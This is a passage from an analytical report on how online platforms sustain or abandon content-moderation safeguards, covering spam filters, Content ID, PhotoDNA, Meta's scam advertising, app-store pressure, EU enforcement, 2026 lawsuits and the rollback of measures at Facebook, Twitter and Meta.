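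The platform also has to sustain its enforcement. In the example with 10,000 new accounts a day, suppose the company moves some investigators to other work and accounts again last ten days instead of two. The number of live accounts rises from 20,000 to 100,000 in eight days. The published rules stay the same, and after those eight days the company removes as many accounts each day as it did before.

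## Abuses that met lasting defences because of law or self-interest

Platforms have filtered spam, matched copies of films and songs, and searched for known images of child sexual abuse for well over a decade, through changes of management and long periods without bad press. They kept up these defences even though a company saves money immediately when it moves investigators to other work. In each case, the company had something of its own to lose if it stopped.

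### Spam filtering

Email providers have their own reasons to filter spam, which drives away users and fills storage that the providers pay for. American law added little pressure. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 sets rules for senders of commercial email but doesn't require providers to filter it. Journalists complained about spam too, but users could see it in their own inboxes, and providers would have had the same reasons to act without the press. Keller and Leerssen, in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, a review of research on content removal, note that platforms often write rules to protect the product. A property site might exclude photographs that show no buildings, and most websites ban spam for comparable reasons.

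In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a spam filter that learns from examples. Suppose half of a woman's incoming mail is spam, and the word "refinance" appears in 5% of the spam but only 0.1% of her other mail. A message containing the word is then 50 times as likely to be spam as not, a probability of 98%. If the message also contains her sister's name, which is 100 times as common in her ordinary mail as in spam, the odds fall from 50:1 to 1:2, and the probability to 33%. The method wrongly treats the words as independent, but it works well enough.

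Such a filter handles changes in wording better than Instagram's list of blocked hashtags did. Every click on "report spam" gives it a new example, so a new spelling works only until enough people report it. Providers also judge mail by more than its wording. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove which domain the mail comes from and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. A domain's good reputation, like a Twitter following, takes time to rebuild.

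Google says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and that it blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Even at that rate, up to 15 million messages a day could get through. Spammers keep trying, and email remains usable because the filters improve as the spam does. If a provider stopped improving its filter, its users would soon complain.

### Copyright and Content ID

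Copyright gave YouTube a legal reason to act as well. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a platform from damages only if the platform removes infringing material once it knows about it. In March 2007 the television company Viacom sued YouTube and Google for more than $1 billion over clips of its programmes. That October YouTube introduced the matching system it now calls Content ID.

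A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a film or song. YouTube's software makes fingerprints of the sound and picture and compares every upload with them. The owner decides in advance whether YouTube should block a matching video, leave it up and share the viewing figures, or leave it up and pay the owner from the advertising income. According to YouTube, owners choose payment more than 90% of the time, so both they and YouTube earn money from copies that other people upload.

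Copyright owners influenced YouTube much more than bad press did, but Viacom's lawsuit only partly explains Content ID. YouTube had promised Warner Music a system of this kind in September 2006, six months before Viacom sued, in a deal to show the label's videos. The law didn't require such a system either. Keller and Leerssen point out that the DMCA expressly disclaims any duty to monitor uploads, and a federal judge twice ruled in YouTube's favour before it settled with Viacom in 2014. YouTube kept Content ID after the case ended, probably because its dealings with studios and record labels had come to depend on it.

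In the first half of 2021, copyright owners made about 722 million claims through Content ID. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of the disputes. The low dispute rate may mean that the software is accurate, or that people don't bother to dispute claims or are afraid to, since an uploader who presses a dispute and loses risks a penalty against the whole channel. People also evade the matching by flipping the picture or changing the speed, much as they did with the Christchurch video.

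YouTube offers Content ID only to copyright owners with large catalogues that people copy often. A photographer whose slideshow turns up on someone else's channel has to find the copy herself and fill in a form to request its removal. The best protection went to the companies that could sue YouTube or refuse to license their work to it.

### Known images of child sexual abuse

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, and Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal law. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash for recognising copies of known images. It shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides the picture into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting numbers stay nearly the same when someone resizes the picture or saves it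 at lower quality. Microsoft gave the technology to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity that collects reports of such images, and Facebook adopted it in 2011.

US law requires a platform that learns of such an image to report it to the centre, and a company that knowingly fails to do so faces a fine. But the law explicitly does not require platforms to search for the images. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the police and throw out evidence they had found without a warrant.

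Most large platforms search anyway, but Apple is an exception. In 2023 Meta's services sent the centre more than 30 million reports and Google sent about 1.5 million, while Apple, under the same duty to report, sent 267. Apple had announced in 2021 that it would check photographs being uploaded to its online storage, but it dropped the plan the following year after strong public objections from security researchers and privacy groups. In this case, publicity worked against the safeguard. The duty to report makes it hard for a company to ignore what it finds, but the company decides whether to look based on its own view of the risks, including the risk to its reputation.

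PhotoDNA works well on known images but, like all hash matching, can't recognise new ones. A platform also can't match images that encryption prevents it from seeing. Reports to the centre fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta had begun to encrypt Messenger by default. Part of the fall came from a change that let companies combine reports about one widely shared image, so the totals don't measure the amount of abuse any better than a count of removals does.

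### The cost of blunt liability

More liability might produce strong defences against other abuses, but the fear of lawsuits, like the fear of headlines, also makes companies err towards removing content.

Let p be the chance that a post is illegal, L the company's loss if it leaves up an illegal post, and W its loss if it removes a lawful one. The company does best to remove the post when

p > W / (W + L)

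Suppose an illegal post could cost a company $10,000 in damages, and removing a lawful one costs it $10 in lost business. The company should then remove any post with more than a 0.1% chance of being illegal, including one that is 99% likely to be lawful.

Keller and Leerssen describe a 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, who examined copyright notices sent to Google and interviewed platform staff. Many smaller companies said they took material down even when they doubted the claim. Google received more than 108 million requests about web search in six months, most of them from automated systems. In the researchers' sample, 28% raised legal questions and 4.2% were plain mistakes, such as a request on behalf of the singer Usher to remove a film of *The Fall of the House of Usher*. The people affected hardly ever objected. Members of the Motion Picture Association of America reported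 eight formal objections to notices covering about 25 million web addresses.

In March 2018 Congress took the same approach to sex trafficking. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, removed part of Section 230's protection from platforms that host trafficking advertisements. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days of the Senate vote, before the bill became law, and said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums where sex workers had exchanged advice. Closing whole sections and forums meant that neither company had to decide which posts involved trafficking, but Craigslist also shut out people looking for dates, most of whom had nothing to do with trafficking.

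The new crime that FOSTA created was of little use to prosecutors. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Justice Department had used it in only one case. Investigators had already seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, under older laws a few days before the president signed FOSTA in April 2018. The auditor reported that the market then scattered across sites that often kept their servers abroad, which made it harder to gather evidence. In a survey published in 2020 by the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling, most online respondents said their finances had become less secure. People who had lost income may have been more likely to respond, and because Backpage closed the same week, it is impossible to say how much of the damage the law caused.

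Copyright owners can give YouTube a reference file to compare with uploads, but no such file exists for trafficking, because an advertisement written by a trafficker may look the same as one written by an independent adult. Heavy liability did more harm where software couldn't recognise the prohibited material, because companies closed whole services.

### Scam advertising

A platform loses something by leaving up spam, piracy or abuse images, but a fraudster who buys an advertisement pays the platform. In November and December 2025, Reuters published investigations based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces these investigations.

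Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. The company earned about $7 billion a year from these. A broader estimate, which included advertisements for illegal gambling and banned goods, came to 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the broader estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a better one.

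Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. By the rule above, a company would choose that threshold if wrongly banning an honest advertiser cost it 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one. That calculation leaves out the victims' losses, because the company doesn't pay them. Below 95%, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win its advertising auctions. This drove some of them away, and Meta earned more from those who stayed. Stone said tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, so the measure probably did some good.

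According to the documents, the team that vetted Meta's advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta earned about $3.5 billion from the riskier scam advertisements every six months, so a team that kept to the limit could have removed less than 4% of that income, even if it never blocked an honest business by mistake. Meta also expected fines of up to $1 billion, an amount it earned from the riskier scam advertisements in less than two months. According to a November 2024 document, leaders decided to act only when a regulator was about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

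Meta's financial interests also shaped its earlier choices. In 2022 managers told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or big brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. In 2023 safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week from users whom fraudsters had messaged. The staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%.

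A short campaign in China suggests that Meta could do much more. Advertisements for scams and banned products made up 19% of its Chinese revenue in 2024. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team after a "follow-up from Zuck", according to a document, and by mid-2025 the share was back at 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

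### How Meta answered regulators over scams

In 2024 fake celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram alarmed Japanese officials. Meta feared the officials would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff knew that the officials tested Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of current advertisements. The staff worked out which names and keywords people in Japan used to look for fraud, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams that came up. They wrote that they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months their searches found no scams for four days running. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose verification. Meta then added the method to a "playbook" for other countries.

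Stone replied that Meta deleted these advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. The first point is a fair defence, since each deletion removed a real scam. The second doesn't follow, because if staff search for the same words as the inspector, they remove the advertisements he would have found and leave the rest up. His searches then become a poor measure of how many scams there are, which makes this an unusually pure example of a reputation-adequate safeguard.

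When Meta was slow to act on scam advertisements in Taiwan, the government required platforms to verify all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed everything the company earned in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In November 2025 the reporter Jeff Horwitz tested Meta's checks by buying advertisements that offered a 10% weekly return. They reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, but Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, which also requires verification.

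Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% over the year. Meta's tests in countries with mandatory verification found an immediate fall in scam advertisements of up to 29%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Taiwan's covers one kind of scam over a longer time, and Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own software and set up a portal for reports. Some of the harm moved to countries without the rule, because Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often there. Meta acknowledged this shift in an internal document.

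Self-interest doesn't fully explain Meta's choice, because Google sells advertising too. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%. Meta estimated that verifying all of its own would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. The companies may have judged the long-term risk to their businesses differently.

The documents were leaked, and Stone said they gave a selective view, disputing their meaning more than their authenticity. The response so far has been mostly litigation that relies on them. The Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in April 2026, much of which rests on Reuters' reporting (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Santa Clara County in California sued in May (CBS News, *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California*), and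 Rhode Island filed a suit in October that cites the same documents (Mint, *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*). These complaints are not independent confirmation, and Meta is fighting them, but they show that news reporting can supply evidence for legal pressure that can outlast the story.

Meta has expanded verification. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and, by Stone's account, 70% of revenue by the end of 2025. The company wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*. Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That total can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, because one advertisement may appear on thousands of screens before Meta removes it.

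### App stores as gatekeepers

A platform may also depend on another company to reach its users. Apple and Google run the official app stores for nearly all smartphones outside China and can refuse an app that moderates too little. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) studied a case where this pressure was applied with almost no publicity.

On 27 July 2022 Google tightened its policy for app developers. It restated its ban on violent threats and broadened a rule about "sensitive events", which, for example, forbids apps from denying well-documented tragedies. McRae found no press coverage of the change. The new policy affected three similar social networks, all popular with the American right, in different ways. Gettr was already in Google's store and could lose its place. Truth Social was trying to get in. Gab had nothing to lose, because it had been out of the store since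 2017 and had no plans to return.

McRae collected 28 million posts by 62,000 users and used software to score how threatening each post was. He then applied a triple-differences design, which adds one more comparison to the difference-in-differences method. Suppose the average score of Gettr's most threatening users falls by 5 points more after the change than the average score of its other users. If the same comparison on Gab gives a difference of 1 point, perhaps because people calm down after an angry spell, the policy's estimated effect is a drop of 4 points.

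Relative to Gab, threats fell further among users whose earlier posts were more threatening, by an extra 40% to 60% of the previous average for each standard deviation. The fall began at once and lasted until the data ended in December 2024. Among people who used both Gettr and Gab, McRae found no sign that threats moved to Gab. That differs from what happened when Amazon shut down Parler, probably because Gettr and Truth Social stayed open and most users had no reason to look for another site.

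Google rejected Truth Social's app on 19 August because of posts that incited violence, and accepted it on 12 October after the company agreed to remove them. About 42% of American smartphones run Google's operating system, so exclusion would have been expensive for the company.

Neither network changed its published rules, and McRae could not see their moderation records. He infers from the timing that moderators removed more posts. He also assumes that the networks moderated everywhere, not just in their Android apps, because separate versions are difficult to run. Parler did run separate versions in 2021, when it hid posts labelled as hateful from iPhone users but left them on its website. However, McRae's data came from the web, so they would not have shown a change limited to the Android apps.

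The policy also reduced legal speech, as the rule about liability predicts. Users who had written about election fraud, vaccines or the Capitol riot wrote less about them, although most of those posts were legal. Google's policy writers are unelected, yet the company can cut a platform off from close to half its market, which gives the platform a strong incentive to remove too much.

### Enforcement of the Digital Services Act

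The European Union has tried to make safety work a continuing legal duty. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta in 2024, the maximum would have been about $9.9 billion, more than the company earned in a year from the riskier scam advertisements.

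Actual penalties have been far smaller. The Commission's first fine under the act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X for misleading users with its blue ticks, keeping an inadequate advertising database and obstructing researchers' access to data. All three failings concern honesty and openness, which a regulator can check more easily than whether a platform removes enough hate speech. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content.

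This work now covers scams. A spokesman told Reuters in late 2025 that the Commission had formally asked Meta how it handled fraudulent advertising and had "doubts about compliance". Poland has since asked the Commission to fine Meta €250 million, IBTimes UK reported in November 2026. Meta would earn that much from riskier scam advertisements in about two weeks, based on its internal figures.

### The 2026 trials of Meta and YouTube

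American plaintiffs have found a way around Section 230 by suing over how a platform works instead of what its users post. The first such case to reach a jury concerned Kaley, who was 20 and said that her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. Her lawyers challenged features such as autoplay and endless feeds. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had caused her substantial harm. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and that more than 1,500 similar cases were waiting.

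The award was small for companies of this size. The judge refused a new trial in June, and the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's notice of appeal in July. YouTube followed within a week (AP, 2026). A notice only starts the appeal process. Throughout the trial, the companies argued that the claims intruded on content that Section 230 protects. If a higher court agrees, the method may fail in many of the other cases too.

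| Case | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube | $6 million | Both companies appealed in July 2026 |
| New Mexico against Meta over young users, two trials | $942 million | Meta said it would appeal the first verdict, of $375 million |
| Coalition of states against Meta over young users | $17 billion to $18 billion | Settled in August 2026, subject to a judge's approval |
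| New Mexico against Meta over privacy and moderation claims | $25 billion | Judge set the amount in October 2026, and Meta plans to appeal |

Meta's settlement with the states, reached in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California, may change more than the verdicts. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide the number of "likes" on minors' posts and accept an independent auditor who can talk directly to the states' lawyers.

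Meta had promoted a voluntary feature called "Take a Break", but an internal document revealed at the trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. A company can truthfully advertise such a feature even if it changes almost nobody's habits. A default that a child can't switch off will reach far more people, although some will enter a false date of birth, as many children under 13 already do.

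Meta was worried about its competitors, because a company that acts alone in limiting teenagers' time may send them to TikTok. The settlement therefore tightens the daily limit to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reported that $5.3 billion of the roughly $18 billion Meta says it will pay depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube.

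New Mexico won its largest award on a different basis, in a suit it brought after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reported that a jury found more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law in September 2026, and that a judge set the penalty at $25 billion the next month. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) adds that the judge thought state law justified more than $219 billion. Meta calls the case a tax on speech and says it is confident of winning on appeal.

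The verdict rested on dozens of public statements by Meta and its executives about how the company handled user data and hate speech, according to *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win* by Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn. The August settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. A company can avoid this kind of liability by moderating as well as it says it does or, more cheaply, by making fewer claims about its moderation.

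## What happens to safeguards when outside pressure weakens or reverses

Companies adopted most platform safeguards in response to scandals, elections or boycotts, and can withdraw them when the pressure fades or when powerful people start to demand less moderation. A court settlement would still bind a company after the public lost interest, but these safeguards have no such backing.

A company can rewrite a published rule, as some AI developers have done with their safety commitments. Less visibly, it can move the staff who enforce the rule to other work, or raise the confidence threshold at which its software removes a post.

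### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook prepared temporary measures, which its employees called "break the glass", for the American presidential election of November 2020. It made 63 such changes to its news feed (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024). The public knows little about most of them. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve, drawing on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the Capitol riot.

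One Facebook measure reduced a post's reach in proportion to the risk that it broke the rules. If software rated a post 40% likely to be hate speech or incitement, the post lost 40% of its distribution. To affect most of the posts that did break the rules, Facebook had to act on low ratings too, which meant showing many innocent posts to fewer people. Executives hesitated before agreeing to this. They ended the measure in early December and brought it back after the riot on 6 January. A similar measure against posts with keywords about voter fraud ended on 30 November, returned after the riot, and ended again in late January.

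Facebook also disbanded the team responsible for this work. In early December it moved the roughly 300 members of Civic Integrity, who monitored abuse of the platform around elections, to other parts of the company, according to *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021).

Frances Haugen, who had worked on that team, said Facebook turned the measures off to put growth ahead of safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) cites an internal spreadsheet listing as many as 22 measures that the company had rolled back. Guy Rosen, the vice president who had answered Sophie Zhang's memo, wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that Facebook kept many measures until the inauguration. He said it lifted others gradually as warning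 signs, such as spikes in user reports, returned to normal. He called it "absurd" to blame the riot on how Facebook had handled part of a much longer list of precautions.

Rosen is right that the rioters and those who incited them were responsible for the riot. But user reports were a poor guide to when the danger had passed. Facebook's own review, which Riley quotes, found that the company had missed the harm done by the wider "Stop the Steal" network because it concentrated on individual violations. The organisers chose their words to avoid its filters. Reports about individual posts could therefore fall while the movement kept growing.

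The best evidence on the measures' effect comes from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a joint project by Meta employees and academics. They examined about a billion posts that American adults had shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021, looking most closely at those with 100 or more shares. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers had rated it false. Daily views of misinformation posts with 100 or more shares fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after, fell to very low levels again in late November, and rose in December as Facebook lifted its measures.

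The December rise fits Haugen's account, but the fall is harder to explain because it began in July, and the researchers date the period of intensive measures from 9 October. They suspect that Facebook made other changes it never disclosed, and the academics among them asked Meta for more detail but did not get it. The study is descriptive because nobody can rerun the election without the measures. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects" but that it was impossible to say which of them mattered.

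Bagchi and colleagues used different data and found a smaller effect. After the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before, and it stayed lower until early March 2021. This decline and a rise in misinformation in December can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news sites, but ordinary users wrote most of the posts that fact-checkers rated false, usually without a link. Facebook's standing penalties for repeated misinformation applied mainly to pages and groups, so these users largely escaped them.

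The temporary measures also complicated research on Facebook's normal behaviour. A well-known experiment in *Science* found that the ordinary feed showed people 41% less untrustworthy content than a feed in date order. Facebook had changed the ordinary feed during the experiment, so part of that difference may have come from safeguards it later removed. The researchers stand by their results, but anyone who assesses a company's safety while it is being unusually careful risks mistaking that care for its normal practice.

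Some measures lasted. Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old because its software could not tell quickly enough which new groups were political, and as of 2024 Jackson knew of no sign that it had resumed. Facebook also kept a limit on invitations to groups, though it had not worked well. According to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations to Stop the Steal groups, which grew large despite the limit. Facebook ended other restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced growth too much for the harm they prevented.

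Employees wanted to make another measure permanent. It slowed posts that reached people through long chains of sharing. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist had estimated that such limits would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and in photographs by half. The company used the measure only in emergencies because, its spokesman said, it suppressed harmless posts as strongly as harmful ones. That is a real drawback, but an advantage of limiting sharing is that nobody has to decide whether a post is true.

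### Twitter after its sale

Facebook relaxed its measures when an emergency seemed to be over, whereas Twitter's safeguards changed because the company got a new owner. Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff within weeks. He restored Donald Trump's account and offered an amnesty to many other suspended users. He also dissolved the Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside volunteers that had advised Twitter on hate speech and other problems since 2016 (The New Daily, 2025).

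Several studies found more hate speech on Twitter in the months after Elon Musk bought it, but this could have been a brief surge by people testing the new owner. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the increase lasted, using 4.7 million English-language posts from the start of 2022 to 9 June 2023. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase, and the increase included racist, homophobic and transphobic slurs. Musk had promised to defeat spam bots, but the study found no reduction in activity by inauthentic accounts, and possibly an increase.

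The researchers say their findings do not support X's claim that users' exposure to hate speech fell after the purchase, The Independent reported. Exposure could fall even if hateful posts became more common. For example, if the number of hateful posts rose by 50% and the platform showed each one to half as many people, total views would fall by a quarter. But likes on hateful posts also rose, which is hard to reconcile with a large fall in views.

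The size of the increase depends partly on which words count as hateful. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that an earlier audit had reached a different figure. The new study attributes the difference largely to the audit counting "retarded", now a common insult among right-wing users, as hate speech. The expert considered the new study's longer period a strength.

Hickey and colleagues do not claim that Musk's decisions caused the increase. He cut moderators, changed the rules and let banned users return at nearly the same time, and the platform's users may also have changed as people joined or left. The study therefore can't show how much harm came from cutting moderators and how much from letting banned users return.

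As the findings on bots show, a company's self-interest does not always protect users from spam. Bots annoy real people, but they can also make user growth look better. Before the sale, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, had alleged that executives turned off measures against spam bots because the company rewarded them for increasing the number of active users.

Many advertisers left X, but the company did not restore its old safeguards. Musk had taken it private, so he did not have to justify the lost advertising to public shareholders. X also ended free access to its data in 2023, which left outsiders with fewer ways to find out whether hate speech has fallen since the study ended.

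### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Under the programme, independent organisations rated posts, and Meta labelled the ones they found false and showed them to fewer people. The programme's replacement, Community Notes, lets users write and rate corrections. Meta also relaxed its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender. Its automated systems would keep looking for illegal and very serious material, but Meta would rely more on user reports for lesser violations.

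In Social Media Today's summary, Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta had been censoring too much. He also acknowledged that the company would catch less of the bad content.

The announcement also reversed Facebook's policy of showing people less news and politics, a safeguard that had grown out of the events of 2020 and 2021. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations for *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Reactions to those posts fell by about 78% over the period, while reactions to posts from shops, sports leagues and other non-news pages rose. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, and Facebook had not lost users.

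The policy reduced the audience of low-quality outlets most, but reputable outlets also lost much of theirs. When Meta ended it, reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality outlets. The data end on 13 February 2025, only five weeks after the announcement. The recovery had also already begun around the November election, so part of it may reflect interest in politics or changes Meta made before announcing them.

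### What Meta's own figures can show

Meta says the new approach has worked. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. To reduce them, it turned off some automated systems and raised the confidence level others needed before acting, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

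Later that year Meta began to publish its precision, the share of its removals that are correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In the first half of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

A platform can make fewer mistaken removals just by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, of which 850 break a rule. That is 150 mistakes and a precision of 85%. If it instead removes only the 400 posts it is surest about, and 360 of those break a rule, precision rises to 90% and mistaken removals fall by 73%. But the other 490 posts that break a rule now stay up. Precision doesn't measure this, because it is calculated only from the posts the platform removed.

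Meta's reported improvement probably came partly from removing less content. If one or two removals in ten were wrong before and about one in ten is wrong now, the error rate has fallen much less than the number of mistakes. The figures don't cover exactly the same countries or types of removal, so the comparison is rough. But Meta also reported acting on less content in many policy areas.

Prevalence, an estimate of how often people see posts that break the rules, should capture some of what precision misses. In its first report after the change, Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged in most areas. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook changed more over the following year and a half.

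| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (starting point) |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

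The share of views going to violent or graphic posts roughly tripled in eighteen months, which is easy to miss in reports that compare one period with the next. On a service with 10 billion views a day, that would mean about 14 million more daily views of such posts. Some of the increase may not be real, because reviewers may now recognise violations that they used to overlook. Not every kind of abuse increased, either. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta began using large language models to find posts that its older systems had missed.

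Prevalence also depends on the rules. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the hate speech rules. If the company changes the rules to allow the posts behind four of those views, prevalence falls to 6 in 10,000, although users see the same posts. Ending fact-checking barely affects prevalence, because most false posts never broke a rule. A survey that asked the same users about their experience before and after these changes could detect the effects of both, but people who are angry about a policy may be more willing to answer.

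In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence. This may make the estimates more accurate, but it will make them harder to compare with those from before 2025. Meta will still write the rules, enforce them and measure the results.

### Retreat or correction

One interpretation is that companies abandoned safety once it stopped being profitable. Gowder makes a more careful version of this argument in *The Problem of Platform Self-control*. He thinks moderation serves a platform's long-term interests, but that companies neglect it because they fear powerful politicians and are tempted by short-term growth. When Facebook employees asked why the company hadn't acted on misinformation from the right-wing site Breitbart, Facebook's head of policy reportedly replied, "Do you want to start a fight with Steve Bannon?"

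Gowder admits that his left-wing politics may bias his judgement, and he finds some support for conservative complaints, such as Twitter's suppression of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden. His argument allows that staff at these companies can care about harm and know what would be best in the long term, but still give in to a politician who could hurt them soon.

The journalist Lauren Goode adds a simpler financial explanation in Hendrix (2025), *Assessing Tech Platform Responses Following the Assassination of Charlie Kirk*. She says companies see moderation as a cost and have little reason to keep spending on something that seems to please nobody. After Kirk, a conservative activist, was shot in September 2025, a colleague of hers opened Instagram and saw a clip of the killing that already had more than 15 million views. It started playing without the warning that Meta's policy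 required. This is weak evidence that the cuts made things worse, because copies of the Christchurch video also got past Facebook in 2019, when the company was under intense pressure to stop them.

The other interpretation is that the earlier rules were excessive and Meta corrected them. Meta's estimate that 10% to 20% of removals were wrong supports this, although the company had a reason to emphasise past mistakes when it announced the change. Some independent research also suggests that people overestimated the harm. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut consenting users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months around the election. The reduction had no measurable effect on the many outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance.

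That result weakens the case for demoting news in general. It is weaker evidence about the emergency measures, because the average user already saw little untrustworthy content and a small minority saw most of it. A safeguard meant to stop a few thousand people from organising violence could succeed without changing the average voter's opinions.

Dave Willner distinguishes between a platform's values and its ability to sort content. Turning off a classifier that is often wrong corrects a sorting error, while allowing insults that the rules used to forbid changes the platform's values, even if the company announces both on the same day as a reduction in mistakes. The 2026 figures on nudity suggest that better sorting can reduce violations without a large increase in wrongful removals. Where Meta narrowed its rules, its figures cannot show whether the change was an improvement, because people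 disagree about what the rules should forbid.

### Which safeguards lasted

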